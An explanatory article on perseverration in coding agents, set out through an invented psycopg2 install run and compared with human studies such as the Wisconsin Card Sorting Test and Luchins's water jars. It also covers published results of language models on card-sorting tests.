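# Perseveration in coding agents: repeating a failed strategy after negative feedback

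## Coding agents, feedback and what counts as perseveration

Perseveration is the repetition of a response after the reason for it has gone. The word comes from clinical psychology, where it describes, for example, people who keep following a rule after hearing that it is wrong. Coding agents are language models that work on software by issuing commands and using the results to choose the next one. They sometimes show a similar pattern, in which an agent runs a command, gets an error, and then runs nearly the same command again. How often this happens depends a good deal on what counts as "the same", which is hard to define because much sensible programming work looks identical to an observer.

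### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To edit a file or run a test, it needs a program around it, which engineers call the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and a few facts about the machine, such as the current folder, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request to run a tool, such as a shell command. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a tool request, which can take hundreds of commands.

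Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a competing agent, describes how the agent typically fixes a failing test suite: it runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for and reads the relevant files, edits them, and runs the tests again. The user can also interrupt at any point and ask for a different approach. Negative feedback, meaning any signal that an attempt failed, can therefore come from the machine or from a person, and the model receives both as text.

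That text is the context, which is everything the model reads before a step, including its own earlier commands and their results. Codex sends each request to the model afresh, so the model can only know about failed attempts that are in the context. The context has a maximum length, called the context window. When a conversation nears this limit, Codex and Claude Code both replace the history with a shorter version, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation can be lost. So an agent that tries something for the second time may no longer have the first failure in its context.

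*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines a harness by four parts: the loop, a tool interface, context management, and controls such as limits and checks. The last two matter most for repetition, because context management determines whether a failure stays visible and controls determine whether a stuck run is stopped. A repeated command in a log therefore results from both the model and the harness, so attributing it to the model alone requires care.

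### A package that will not install

In an invented run, a user asks an agent to get a Python web application's tests to pass on a fresh Linux machine. The application needs psycopg2, a library that connects Python programs to a PostgreSQL database, but the machine does not have it. The agent tries to install it with pip, Python's package installer.

1. The agent runs `pip install psycopg2`. The installation fails with the error "pg_config executable not found".
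2. The agent runs `pip install psycopg2` again and gets the same error.
3. It runs `pip install --no-cache-dir psycopg2`, which makes pip ignore its stored downloads. Same error.
4. It asks pip for an older version of psycopg2. Same error.
5. It downloads the source code and starts the build by hand with `python setup.py build`. Same error.

The run is a made-up example that uses a real error. pip is trying to compile psycopg2 from source code, which requires a small program called pg_config that isn't on the machine. The full error message is in Debian's *setup.py*, a copy of the library's build script, and a few lines down it includes a suggestion to install `psycopg2-binary` to avoid building from source. That package is already compiled and, according to *Installation* in Psycopg's manual, needs none of the build tools. The agent could have run `pip install psycopg2-binary` at the second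 step, since the package name had been in its context from the first.

### Four look-alikes

The second step is an identical repeat, the plainest case of perseveration. Nothing on the machine had changed since the first attempt, so the program was still missing and the command could only fail again. A harness can detect such repeats mechanically. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) describes one that checks the record of a run for fixed patterns, such as the same command followed by the same failure, and then prompts the model to do something else.

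Exact matching would miss the next three steps because each command is new. All three still try to compile psycopg2 on a machine without pg_config, and changing the stored downloads, the version number or the way the build is started doesn't fix that. Recognizing that the agent is only varying the details of one strategy requires knowing what the commands do.

*SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work with scientific tools, distinguishes between repeating the exact action after a failure, calling the same tool with different inputs, and calling a different tool. These categories are easy to compute and improve on matching commands, but they would misclassify the install run if pip counts as a tool. Moving from pip to a manually started build would count as a change of tool, even though the strategy is the same. The move from `psycopg2` to `psycopg2-binary`, the only one that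 gives up compiling, would be classed as a change of input.

In a variant of this case, the agent concludes after the first error that the machine has no C compiler, installs one, and runs `pip install psycopg2` again. A source build does need a compiler, among other things, but the lack of one did not cause this error, so the error comes back. The command and the failure look the same in the log as in the identical repeat, but the agent had changed the machine in between, and the second attempt tested a guess. Its mistake was the diagnosis. If it now drops the compiler theory, it has used the feedback, but if it installs another compiler, and then another version of that one, the misdiagnosis has turned into perseveration.

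Good repairs can leave the same trace. Suppose the agent installs the system package libpq-dev, which usually includes pg_config, and reruns the command. It now fails because the file Python.h is missing. The agent installs the Python header files and reruns the command, which succeeds. The log contains three identical commands and two failures, although the agent did nothing wrong. The error changed between attempts, which is usually a sign of progress.

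Repeating a failed action is sometimes reasonable, because some failures go away by themselves. A flaky test both passes and fails on the same code, so its failure may or may not mean a new problem, as Listfield (2017) points out in *Where do our flaky tests come from?*, a post on Google's testing blog. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) notes that programmers commonly rerun the failed test and accept the result if one rerun passes, though the reruns take computing time. Retrying can also help when a server is slow or overloaded. By default, pip retries a connection at most five times, according to its manual. Microsoft advises programmers to retry at once after a rare fault such as a corrupted network packet, to retry after a delay if the service is busy, and to cancel if the fault is not transient or a repeat is unlikely to succeed. The missing pg_config clearly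 calls for cancelling.

Repeated failures are evidence that the code is broken, even when the test is flaky. If a test passes half the time when the code works, and the reruns are independent, it will fail five times in a row about 3% of the time. If it passes nine times out of ten, it will fail twice in a row only 1% of the time. No fixed number of retries is right for every case, because the number of failures needed to make broken code the better explanation depends on how flaky the test was to begin with.

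### The working definition

A coding agent perseverates, then, when the same strategy continues after feedback that should have ended it, while an alternative is available.

The definition is about strategies because an agent can vary its commands while keeping the same strategy, as in the install run, or repeat a command without perseverating, as in the successful repair, which uses one command three times. Theَphrase "should have ended it" excludes the flaky test and the slow server, at least until there have been many failures. Applying it requires judging roughly what a competent programmer would conclude from the same text, and two competent programmers will sometimes disagree.

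Whether an alternative is available can also be arguable. Psycopg's documentation describes the precompiled package as meant for beginners and advises building from source for production use, but the precompiled package is good enough for running a test suite. If the user had asked for a production server, the agent would have had a decent reason to stay with the source build, but no reason to keep retrying it without pg_config, which it could have installed first. An agent with no permission to install anything else and no other route to the goal is stuck. It ought to stop and report the problem, but if it keeps retrying, that is a different failing from perseveration.

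None of this explains why an agent perseverates. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose the term "feedback blindness" for language models' tendency to repeat earlier plans without taking in the results of their tools. They borrow from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, which distinguishes closed-loop systems, which use their output to correct themselves, from open-loop systems, which do not. In the install run, the harness closes the loop by passing every error to the model, but the agent behaves as if the loop were open. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent has to monitor its own reasoning for loops, and that no feedback from the environment can correct this fault. That seems too strong for the install run, where a single sentence from the user might well be enough to correct the agent.

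The opposite error is switching or giving up too soon. In card-sorting tests, psychologists call it "failure to maintain set" when a person abandons a rule that is still working. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) uses the term "premature switching" for a related behaviour, leaving a goal earlier than the task requires. In the install example, the agent might install libpq-dev and see the new error about Python.h. It then needs only one more package, but it might start rewriting the application for a different database or tell the user that the tests cannot run on this machine.

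Any rule that makes an agent abandon failing strategies sooner will also make it abandon some that were about to work. Lewis acknowledges that automatic loop-breaking can "interrupt useful repetition". An agent that changed its approach after every error would never perseverate but would be close to useless, so a count of perseverative errors means little without a count of premature switches.

### Training on outcomes

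One suspected source of perseveration is the way developers train these models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final result is correct. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a training recipe for agents, uses a typical version in which a whole run scores 1 if it completes the task in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. It also rewards individual steps, where a tool call scores 1 only if it exactly matches a reference call, so someone has to know the right call in advance. An outcome reward needs only a check at the end, but on hard tasks very few runs get any reward, which leaves the model little to learn from.

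For the install run, an outcome reward might be 1 if the application's tests pass. An agent that made all five failed attempts and then installed `psycopg2-binary` could earn 1, and so could an agent that installed it straight away. Repetition affects the score only by using up the agent's remaining steps.

In single-turn training, the model reads a question, answers once and gets a score. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim as maximising the expected value of $R(x,y)$, where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $R$ the reward. A wrong answer lowers the score, but the model never has to respond to being told it was wrong. In multi-turn training, it does. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model receives the task and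 all earlier actions and observations, chooses an action, and gets a new observation. A checker scores the run at the end. (A "turn" here is one action with its result, while Bolin uses the word for everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply.) *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that single-turn methods assume a reward directly follows an action. In a long run the reward comes much later, so it is hard to work out which steps earned it.

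Two opposed expectations about outcome rewards come out of this. One is that such training narrows a model to its favourite answer. Liu and colleagues argue for this, in the case of single-turn training, by way of the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent attempts at a question are identical:

$$\mathrm{Coll}(q) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)^2$$

Here $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$. If a model gives ten answers equal probability, two attempts agree 10% of the time. If training has raised one answer's probability to 90%, they agree at least 81% of the time, whether that answer is right or wrong. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the second attempt comes from the same distribution as the first, so that reading "try again" changes nothing. A model that uses the feedback could change its probabilities after a failure.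 Experiments are needed to test whether single-turn training weakens that ability.

The other expectation is that training on outcomes teaches a model to recover from mistakes, provided it is exposed to its own mistakes during training. Among runs that start badly, the ones that end well will often be those in which the agent changed course, and the reward makes such runs more probable. Liu and colleagues support this with a formal argument that the best strategy that takes account of earlier failures can never do worse than the best one that ignores them, since ignoring them is always an option. But training may not find that best strategy. An outcome reward also reinforces everything else that happened in a successful run, including useless retries. If the training tasks contain enough flaky tests and slow servers, retrying will often have worked, and a model could plausibly learn to retry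 even where retrying never works.

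## People who keep to a rule after being told it is wrong

The usual measure of perseveration in people is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a card game with a hidden rule. David Grant and Esta Berg published it in 1948, and clinicians still use it, now often on a screen. Kolb (2022), in *Brenda Milner*, traces the idea to experiments in which animals learned a rule and then had to respond differently when the experimenter suddenly changed it. Monkeys, dogs and cats with damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead, did badly in these experiments. Grant, who worked at the University of Wisconsin, wanted a version for humans.

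### The card-sorting test

The person sees four key cards in a row, showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. They also get a pack of 128 cards with the same colours, shapes and numbers in other combinations, and have to place each one under a key card. A card with two red crosses, for instance, belongs under the red triangle by colour, under the green stars by number and under the yellow crosses by shape. The examiner doesn't say which rule applies, only whether each placement is "correct" or "incorrect".

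After the person places ten cards correctly in a row, the examiner changes the rule without announcing it. If the first rule was colour, sorting by colour is now wrong. The person has to find the new rule by trial and error and then keep to it for another ten cards. Each run of ten counts as a completed category. The test ends after six categories or when the pack runs out, and there is no time limit.

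The standard manual for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Robert Heaton and colleagues revised in 1993, includes sixteen scores. Nyhus and Barceló (2009), in *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the cognitive assessment of prefrontal executive functions*, note that many researchers use only two or three, such as the number of completed categories, perseverative errors and non-perseverative errors.

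### Which errors count as perseverative

A perseverative error is, roughly, a wrong card placement that follows the old rule. The exact definition is much more complicated, and people who score the test by hand often get it wrong. For this reason, *An improved diagrammatic procedure for interpreting and scoring the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (Howlett and Moseley, 2024) turns the manual's rules into a decision tree.

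Suppose a woman has just made ten correct placements by colour, and the rule has changed to shape. Her next six cards might go like this:

| Card | She places it under | It matches by | Examiner's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two red crosses | Red triangle | Colour | Incorrect | Perseverative error |
| One green circle | Green stars | Colour | Incorrect | Perseverative error |
| Three blue circles | Blue circles | Colour and shape | Correct | Perseverative response, no error |
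| Four yellow stars | Yellow crosses | Colour | Incorrect | Perseverative error |
| Three red stars | Yellow crosses | Number | Incorrect | Non-perseverative error |
| One blue cross | Yellow crosses | Shape | Correct | Correct |

She starts ignoring feedback only on the second card after the rule changes. She had no way of knowing about the change on the first card, so she could have avoided that error only by luck, but it still counts as perseverative. A healthy person who completes all six categories goes through five such changes, so a handful of perseverative errors is normal.

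The placement of the blue circles is ambiguous because it fits both the old rule, colour, and the new one, shape. The manual counts an ambiguous placement as perseverative if it fits the old rule and lies between two unambiguous perseverative errors. Hers meets both conditions, so it is a perseverative response, although the examiner called it correct. Scoring has to wait until the test is over because the score of one card can depend on the cards after it.

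Howlett and Moseley call the rule a person clings to the "perseverated-to principle." It need not be the previous correct rule, although they point out that the scientific literature often confuses the two. If the woman had kept sorting by number after the fifth card, her third unambiguous number error in a row would have made number the new perseverated-to principle, and the scorer would have counted her number errors as perseverative from the second one on. So the score also covers people who get stuck on a guess of their own that was never right.

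Howlett and Moseley doubt that it matters much whether researchers count perseverative responses or perseverative errors, since the two scores are highly correlated. Some clinicians prefer errors because they find it odd to penalize a patient for a correct answer.

The woman's fifth placement was wrong but sensible. She had given up colour and was trying number, which is how people find a new rule. *Age effects on EEG correlates of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* separates these "efficient" errors from errors of distraction, while the standard count of non-perseverative errors combines them. Heaton's manual also has a score for losing a rule that works, called failure to maintain set. It goes up when someone makes an error after five to nine correct placements in a row.

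### Milner's surgical patients

Brenda Milner, a psychologist at the Montreal Neurological Institute, made the test famous. Wilder Penfield and the institute's other surgeons treated severe epilepsy by removing parts of the brain, and drew diagrams of what they removed. Before brain scans existed, few researchers knew so precisely where their patients' damage was.

In 1963 Milner published results from 71 patients whom she had tested before and after surgery. According to Martínez Toledo and Cuesta Torres, in *Effects of different brain lesions on card sorting*, a Spanish summary of her paper, she added 23 people who had had their operations some time earlier. Eighteen of the 71 had surgery on the dorsolateral part of the frontal lobe, its upper and outer surface. The other patients, who served as the comparison, lost tissue elsewhere, such as the underside of the frontal lobe (the orbitofrontal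 part), the temporal lobe at the side of the head, or the parietal lobe further back. Kolb gives these averages, from a chapter that Milner published in 1964:

| Site of surgery | Categories before | Categories after | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral frontal | 3.3 | 1.4 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Orbitofrontal and temporal | 5.3 | 4.9 | 24.7 | 27.6 |
| Back of the brain | 4.5 | 4.6 | 39.8 | 31.0 |

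The dorsolateral patients did worse than the others even before surgery, presumably because their seizures came from tissue that was already unhealthy. Afterwards they got much worse, while the other groups improved or barely changed. No patient with dorsolateral damage got beyond the third category.

Someone who sorted all 128 cards by colour would make about 88 errors, not far above the dorsolateral patients' 73. The first ten placements would complete a category, and after that colour would be right on about one card in four, if every combination of colour, shape and number is equally common. But someone who placed the cards at random would make about 96 errors, so a high total does not by itself show perseveration. Milner's stronger evidence was that patients with dorsolateral damage made more perseverative errors than the others, and made more of them after surgery than before, while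 the other patients made fewer. Non-perseverative errors did not differ significantly between the groups. She concluded that the dorsolateral patients completed so few categories because they could not leave a rule, rather than because they were easily distracted.

She also checked whether these patients did worse simply because they had lost more tissue. The five with the smallest dorsolateral removals still did worse than the twelve with the largest removals elsewhere. Some patients may have made little effort, since they sorted very fast and put nearly all the cards in one or two piles, but patients who took their time did just as badly.

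Kolb describes similar behaviour in a later drawing test, in which people had five minutes to invent as many abstract doodles as they could. After several minutes, one patient with frontal damage had produced four very similar drawings. When the examiner encouraged her to draw something else, she drew three stick figures, which broke the rule against drawing recognizable things.

### Damage in other parts of the brain

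For decades after Milner's study, clinicians took a poor result on the card test as a sign of frontal damage, despite some earlier evidence against this. In 1951, Hans-Lukas Teuber and colleagues had tested 60 men with war wounds to the front, middle or back of the brain, twenty in each group, and those with wounds at the back made the most errors. Nyhus and Barceló believe that researchers overlooked this result because it did not fit Milner's account. In 1974, Drewe compared 43 patients with frontal damage and 48 with damage elsewhere, and the results supported Milner on perseverative errors. But the patients who completed the fewest categories had damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobe, where the two halves of the brain face each other, and not to the dorsolateral part.

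Later studies raised doubts about the test's ability to identify frontal damage. In 1991 Anderson and colleagues found no differences on any of the main scores between patients with frontal damage, damage elsewhere or both. They could classify only 62% of the patients correctly from their results, while random guessing between "frontal" and "not frontal" would have got half right. Corcoran and Upton (1993) found more perseverative errors after damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe best known for its role in memory, than after frontal damage. Other researchers reported poor scores after damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and to structures below the cortex.

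Still, Milner was partly right. A meta-analysis by Demakis (2003) combined 42 studies, with 644 frontal patients and 705 others, and found that the frontal patients made more perseverative errors on average. But the two groups could still overlap a great deal, which matters to a clinician judging an individual patient. In *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance in patients with focal frontal and posterior brain damage*, Stuss, Levine and colleagues tested 46 patients, each with a single area of damage. According to Nyhus and Barceló's summary, most of the frontal groups did poorly, but patients with damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes' inner surface did not. The word "frontal" may therefore cover too many different injuries to be much use here.

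The test also requires a person to discover a rule, remember it, ignore the other features of the cards and respond to the word "incorrect". Trouble with any of these will lower the number of categories the person completes. Brain scans of healthy people taking the test show activity in a wide network that includes the temporal and parietal lobes.

The test can still be useful for measuring behaviour. Anderson and colleagues thought it could identify perseverative tendencies, even if it could not locate brain damage. A bigger problem for measuring behaviour is the lack of data on the opposite error, dropping a rule that is still correct. Only four of the twenty studies in Nyhus and Barceló's table report these "failures to maintain set", and none of the four found a difference between groups. It is hard to tell from the other studies whether patients who perseverated less were also better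 at keeping a rule.

### Knowing the rule and not following it

Some patients can repeat the correct rule while breaking it, so perseveration does not always mean that the person has misunderstood or forgotten the rule. In *An experimental analysis of the behavioral disturbance produced by a left frontal arachnoidal endothelioma*, Luria, Pribram and Homskaya (1964) describe a 43-year-old office worker in Moscow with a large tumour that pressed on both frontal lobes. They tested her at the bedside with simple tasks.

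In one of these, she had to tap twice whenever the examiner tapped once. She repeated the instruction correctly but then tapped once. In another, she had to raise her left hand at the word "one" and her right hand at "two". She made no mistakes in eight practice trials in which she only had to say "left" or "right". As soon as she had to move as well, her movements stopped matching her words, and she said "right" while raising her left hand.

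The examiners also gave her black and white checkers and asked for a row that repeated one black and two whites. She could recite the pattern as she worked, but she laid out something simpler, such as alternating pairs. A written list of the colours did not help either. She succeeded only when the examiners wrote "black" in black and "white" in white, so that she could copy the colour of each word.

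To rule out poor comprehension, Luria and colleagues laid out two to twelve pieces of paper with symbols on them and asked her to name them all and then pick out a particular one. She did this easily, however many there were. So she could understand, remember and follow an instruction when the task was to find an object.

It is less clear whether she knew she was making mistakes. Luria and colleagues write that she could "on many occasions" recognize an error but was often unable to correct it. Their transcripts partly support this. When asked whether she had laid out the checkers properly, she replied that she "became confused", and her next attempt was no better. But in the tapping task she mostly called her wrong answers correct. Once she admitted an error, but when the examiner asked what she should have done, she insisted that she had done it correctly. Luria and colleagues noticed that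 she tended to compare her movement with the examiner's instead of with the instruction. If the examiner showed a finger and she showed a finger too, she was satisfied, although the instruction called for a fist.

The examiners also tested whether she could spot the same mistakes in a third person, who made them on purpose. She did somewhat better than with her own, but the examiners considered the result inconclusive and could not repeat the test because her condition got worse. She died about a day after surgery. The tumour had distorted much of her brain, including areas that control movement, so we can't tell from her case which part of the damage was responsible. Her case does show that a person can state a rule correctly and still be unable to act on it.

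Healthy three-year-olds do something similar. In the 1990s, Philip Zelazo and colleagues studied this with a much simpler card game, the Dimensional Change Card Sort. The child sees two trays, marked for example with a blue rabbit and a red boat, and has to sort cards showing red rabbits and blue boats. Most three-year-olds can sort the cards by colour, which is the first task. The experimenter then says they are now playing the shape game, in which rabbits go with the rabbit and boats with the boat, but many three-year-olds keep sorting by colour. When asked where the rabbits go in the shape game, they often point to the correct tray but then put the next red rabbit with the red boat. By the age of five, most children switch without trouble.

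In the children's task, unlike the Wisconsin test, the experimenter states the new rule, so the children's errors cannot come from failing to discover it. In the standard version, the experimenter also does not tell the children when a placement is wrong, so their errors do not show that they would ignore such feedback.

Psychologists disagree about the cause. Zelazo and colleagues argued that the children know both pairs of rules but cannot yet connect them with a higher rule about which pair to use. Others think that the children's attention sticks to the first feature, so that a child who has been sorting by colour still sees a red rabbit first as a red thing. The children's answers to the experimenter's questions do not show which explanation is right, because a question such as "where do the rabbits go?" already specifies the shape, so the child has no conflict to resolve.

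### Stuck on the old rule or blind to the new one

People may also fail to change rules because the new rule concerns something they have learned to ignore. While colour is correct in the Wisconsin test, shape is a distraction, and people who sort well learn to ignore it. Researchers who study learning in animals call the resulting difficulty "learned irrelevance". Someone with this problem may be willing to give up colour but keep overlooking shape. They then have only number and colour left to try, and every return to colour counts as a perseverative error, so the test doesn't distinguish them from someone who is reluctant to give up colour.

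Owen, Roberts and colleagues (1993), in *Contrasting mechanisms of impaired attentional set-shifting in patients with frontal lobe damage*, designed a computer test that can. On each trial, the person chooses one of two patterns, and the computer replies "correct" or "wrong". After six correct choices in a row, the test moves on to the next stage, and a person who needs more than 50 trials for a stage has to stop. In the early stages, the same feature, such as shape, always matters, though the particular shapes change. The last two stages require a shift to a different feature, and everyone does this in two versions:

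- In the perseveration version, shape has mattered so far and lines have been irrelevant. Now the lines disappear and a new feature takes over, such as whether the shapes are solid or hollow. Shape is still visible, so a person can cling to it. Nobody has learned to ignore solidity, because it was not there before.
- In the learned-irrelevance version, colour has mattered and number has been irrelevant. Now colour disappears, number becomes the feature that matters, and size appears as a new distraction. There is no colour left to cling to, so the remaining obstacle is the habit of ignoring number.

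Owen and colleagues tested 18 patients who had had frontal-lobe surgery, 49 people with Parkinson's disease, which often causes similar trouble with card sorting, and 25 healthy people. In the perseveration version, the frontal patients averaged 13.6 errors in the last two stages, against 6.8 for the healthy group. In the learned-irrelevance version, both groups made far fewer errors and did not differ significantly. So the frontal patients' trouble was in leaving the old feature, since they had no unusual difficulty attending to one that had been irrelevant. The healthy group also did worse in the perseveration version, which suggests that some attachment to an old rule is normal.

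The patients with Parkinson's disease showed that the two problems can occur separately. The 23 who took L-dopa, the standard drug, did as well as healthy people in the perseveration version but worse in the learned-irrelevance version, the reverse of the frontal patients' results. The 26 who had not yet started treatment did worse than healthy people in both.

Owen and colleagues suggest from this that L-dopa may protect against perseveration. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because they compared different people instead of testing the same people on and off the drug, and those on L-dopa had more advanced disease. The contrast between the frontal patients and the treated Parkinson's patients is more convincing. If the frontal patients were merely unmotivated or generally poor at learning, they should have done badly in both versions, and all groups did about equally well in the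 earlier stage with new shapes or colours. Owen and colleagues could not confirm Milner's emphasis on the dorsolateral region. They saw no obvious relation between the site of the surgery and the amount of perseveration, though they had few patients with each type of damage.

Later researchers addressed the same ambiguity with mathematical models that estimate how strongly a person learns from each "incorrect".

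### Sandson and Albert's three kinds

Owen and colleagues describe their patients with frontal lobe damage as "stuck in set". The term comes from Sandson and Albert's 1984 classification, which distinguishes three kinds of perseveration by what the patient does, which mental process fails, and where the brain damage tends to be.

*Stuck-in-set perseveration* means keeping to a category or framework that no longer applies, as in the card test. Sandson and Albert linked it to frontal damage and to a failure of executive functions, the processes people use to plan and control their actions. *Recurrent perseveration* means repeating an earlier response when a new question calls for a different one. They attributed it to memory traces of the earlier response that stay too active, and linked it to damage at the back of the left half of the brain. *Continuous perseveration* means being unable to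 stop an action. It is a fault in the control of movement, and the damage is most often in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

The patient in Moscow showed behaviour that fits all three kinds. When the examiners asked for the opposite of "full", she correctly answered "hungry", but she then gave the same answer for "long" and "healthy", which is recurrent perseveration. When they asked her to shake hands three times, she kept shaking, which is continuous perseveration. Her simplified rows of checkers come closest to stuck-in-set perseveration. Her tumour affected so much of the brain that her case cannot be used to test the anatomical part of the classification.

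Recurrent perseveration can also occur against a person's will, which is quite different from believing in an outdated rule. The essay *Perseveration happens! (2007)* describes people who speak fluently but use wrong words after damage to the left temporal lobe. They intend to say the requested word but, to their own surprise, say an earlier one.

The kinds of perseveration are not sharply distinct. In 77 patients with damage below the cortex, recurrent errors formed a separate group, but stuck-in-set errors tended to occur in the same people as continuous errors. This supports treating repeated words separately from repeated strategies, but gives less reason to separate repeated strategies from repeated movements.

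### Luchins's water jars

Perseveration does not require brain damage or a young age. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which healthy people got stuck on a method after only a few minutes of practice. They had to measure out an amount of water with three jars, A, B and C, and as much water as they liked. In one problem, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. The solution is to fill B, pour water from it into A once and into C twice, and keep what remains:

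$$B - A - 2C = 127 - 21 - 2 \times 3 = 100$$

The practice group solved five problems in a row that all required this method. They then got problems with a shorter solution. According to *Einstellung effect*, an encyclopedia article on the experiment, a control group started with these later problems and had no practice. Luchins's numbers for them were:

| Problem | A | B | C | Target | Result of B − A − 2C | Short method |
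|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| 8 | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C |
| 9 | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |
| 10 | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 22 | A + C |
| 11 | 14 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 6 | A − C |

The practised method fails in problem 9, giving 42 units instead of 25. Filling A and pouring off C once gives the right amount. Luchins included the problem to break the habit, then used problems 10 and 11 to see whether people returned to it.

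Later accounts usually report that about 83% of the practice group used the long method where a short one was available, and that 64% failed to solve problem 9, compared with 5% of the control group. Both groups had the same jars and target, so the practice must have made the difference. Luchins called this the *Einstellung* effect, after a German word for a mental attitude or setting.

Only problem 9 comes close to perseveration in the sense of the card test. In the other four, the long method still gives the right answer, so a person who uses it gets no sign that anything is wrong. Staying with a method that has just worked five times is reasonable there, and it only takes a little extra pouring. In problem 9, the long method gives 42 instead of 25, which anyone who does the arithmetic can see. But the 64% who failed may have done so in different ways. Some may have tried the long method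 again and again, while others may have given it up at once and searched among equally complicated ones. The percentage does not separate these groups, whereas the card test, despite its complications, records every choice.

Luchins tried several ways to weaken the effect. He told some participants to pay more attention (Binz and Schulz, 2021). In one variation, he had people write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems, and many of them still used the long method. Most attempts by experimenters to prevent or break the habit had little success.

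The amount of practice seems to matter, although Luchins had the impression that it did not. Crooks and McNeil gave people 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems before the ones with a short solution, and flexibility fell steadily with more practice. In the Wisconsin test, the rule changes for everyone after ten correct placements in a row, so the test cannot show how much the length of a successful run affects how hard the rule is to give up.

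## Card-sorting tests given to language models

A language model can take the Wisconsin test as a conversation. Each message describes a card, such as "two red triangles", and four key cards. The model replies with the number of a key card, and the next message begins with "correct" or "incorrect". The earlier cards and answers usually stay in the context. Researchers have run versions of this test since 2024, and their results seem to conflict. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026), first released in April 2025, reports scores that would suggest cognitive impairment in a person. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) appeared a month later.

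### Low scores and human-level scores

De Langis and colleagues mainly tested six open models from 2024: a small and a large version each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. They later added two models that accept images. Each model sorted 102 cards, and the rule changed every 10 to 15 cards whether or not the model had found it. No card fitted two rules. Because small changes in wording can shift a model's score, the researchers used 30 variants of the prompt for each task, with different wording and layouts.

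With instructions close to those given to people, the models sorted between 12% and 41% of the cards correctly. Healthy adults got about 77% right in a 1997 study that used different cards. Someone who sorted every card by colour would get about a third right, so most of the models did no better than a person who ignores the feedback. Explicit advice to keep a rule after "correct" and change it after "incorrect" helped some of the models, and the best score rose to 52%. Neither perseverative nor other errors became rarer as the models saw more cards under a new rule.

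Perseverative errors made up 0–10% of the answers, compared with 12% for healthy adults. The low rate isn't a sign of flexibility, because a model that never finds a rule has no rule to persist with, and nearly all its mistakes are counted as non-perseverative. The figures are still odd, since a model that picked key cards at random would match the old rule about a fifth of the time. The researchers' method of classifying answers may explain part of the gap.

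Hao and colleagues tested three leading commercial models of mid-2024 on a 64-card version of the test, in which the rule changes after ten correct answers in a row. They showed the cards as images or as text, and asked the models either to answer at once or to reason step by step first. Each model did ten runs in each condition. The table gives the average number of completed categories, with perseverative errors in brackets.

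| Condition | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, immediate answer | 0.1 (1.7) | 0.2 (6.2) | 0.1 (3.1) |
| Text, immediate answer | 0.4 (10.1) | 0.3 (11.6) | 0.5 (15.9) |
| Image, reasoning first | 2.9 (7.4) | 2.5 (7.6) | 4.8 (7.2) |
| Text, reasoning first | 4.8 (6.8) | 4.6 (7.6) | 5.0 (6.3) |

Thirty healthy people aged 20 to 35 averaged 4.7 categories and 6.9 perseverative errors on a web version of the test. By that standard, models reached the "human-level" performance in the title only when they reasoned first, and only Claude did so with images. Without reasoning, all three models failed almost completely. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* mostly prompted models for only an answer, so its main results are comparable to the top two rows of the table, and they agree with those rows.

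Reasoning helped small models much less. De Langis and colleagues also tried two reasoning models with about 8 billion parameters. One, a version of Llama, got 14–30% right, no better than the ordinary Llama of the same size. The other, Qwen3-8B, got 53% right with one prompt and 22% with another. The models' reasoning often ran past a 30,000-token limit without reaching an answer. At one point Qwen3-8B began to switch prematurely, writing that its last answer had been correct and then adding, "But maybe the rule changed?"

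### Runs that never left the first rule

The averages in the table understate how severely some runs perseverated. When GPT-4o answered at once from text, it completed an average of 0.3 categories. The spread of the scores shows that three of the ten runs completed one category each and the other seven completed none. Hao and colleagues count an error as perseverative only if it follows the previously correct rule, so all the perseverative errors must come from those three runs, an average of about 39 each.

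The three runs needed 12 cards on average for the first category, which left 52. If one card in four happens to fit both the old rule and the new one, a model that kept to its first rule until the end would make

$$52 \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 39$$

errors. GPT-4o apparently found a rule in three runs and then hardly ever left it. The same calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives about 32 perseverative errors per run out of a possible 36, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro about 25 out of 34. These are only twelve runs altogether, but they are the clearest case of stuck-in-set behaviour in any of the card-sorting studies.

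When the same models reasoned before answering, they made six to eight perseverative errors over four or five rule changes. The first error after a change is normally unavoidable, so few of these errors could have been prevented. Writing out a thought such as "colour was wrong, so try shape" may explain the difference, since the model then reads the rejected rule before it answers.

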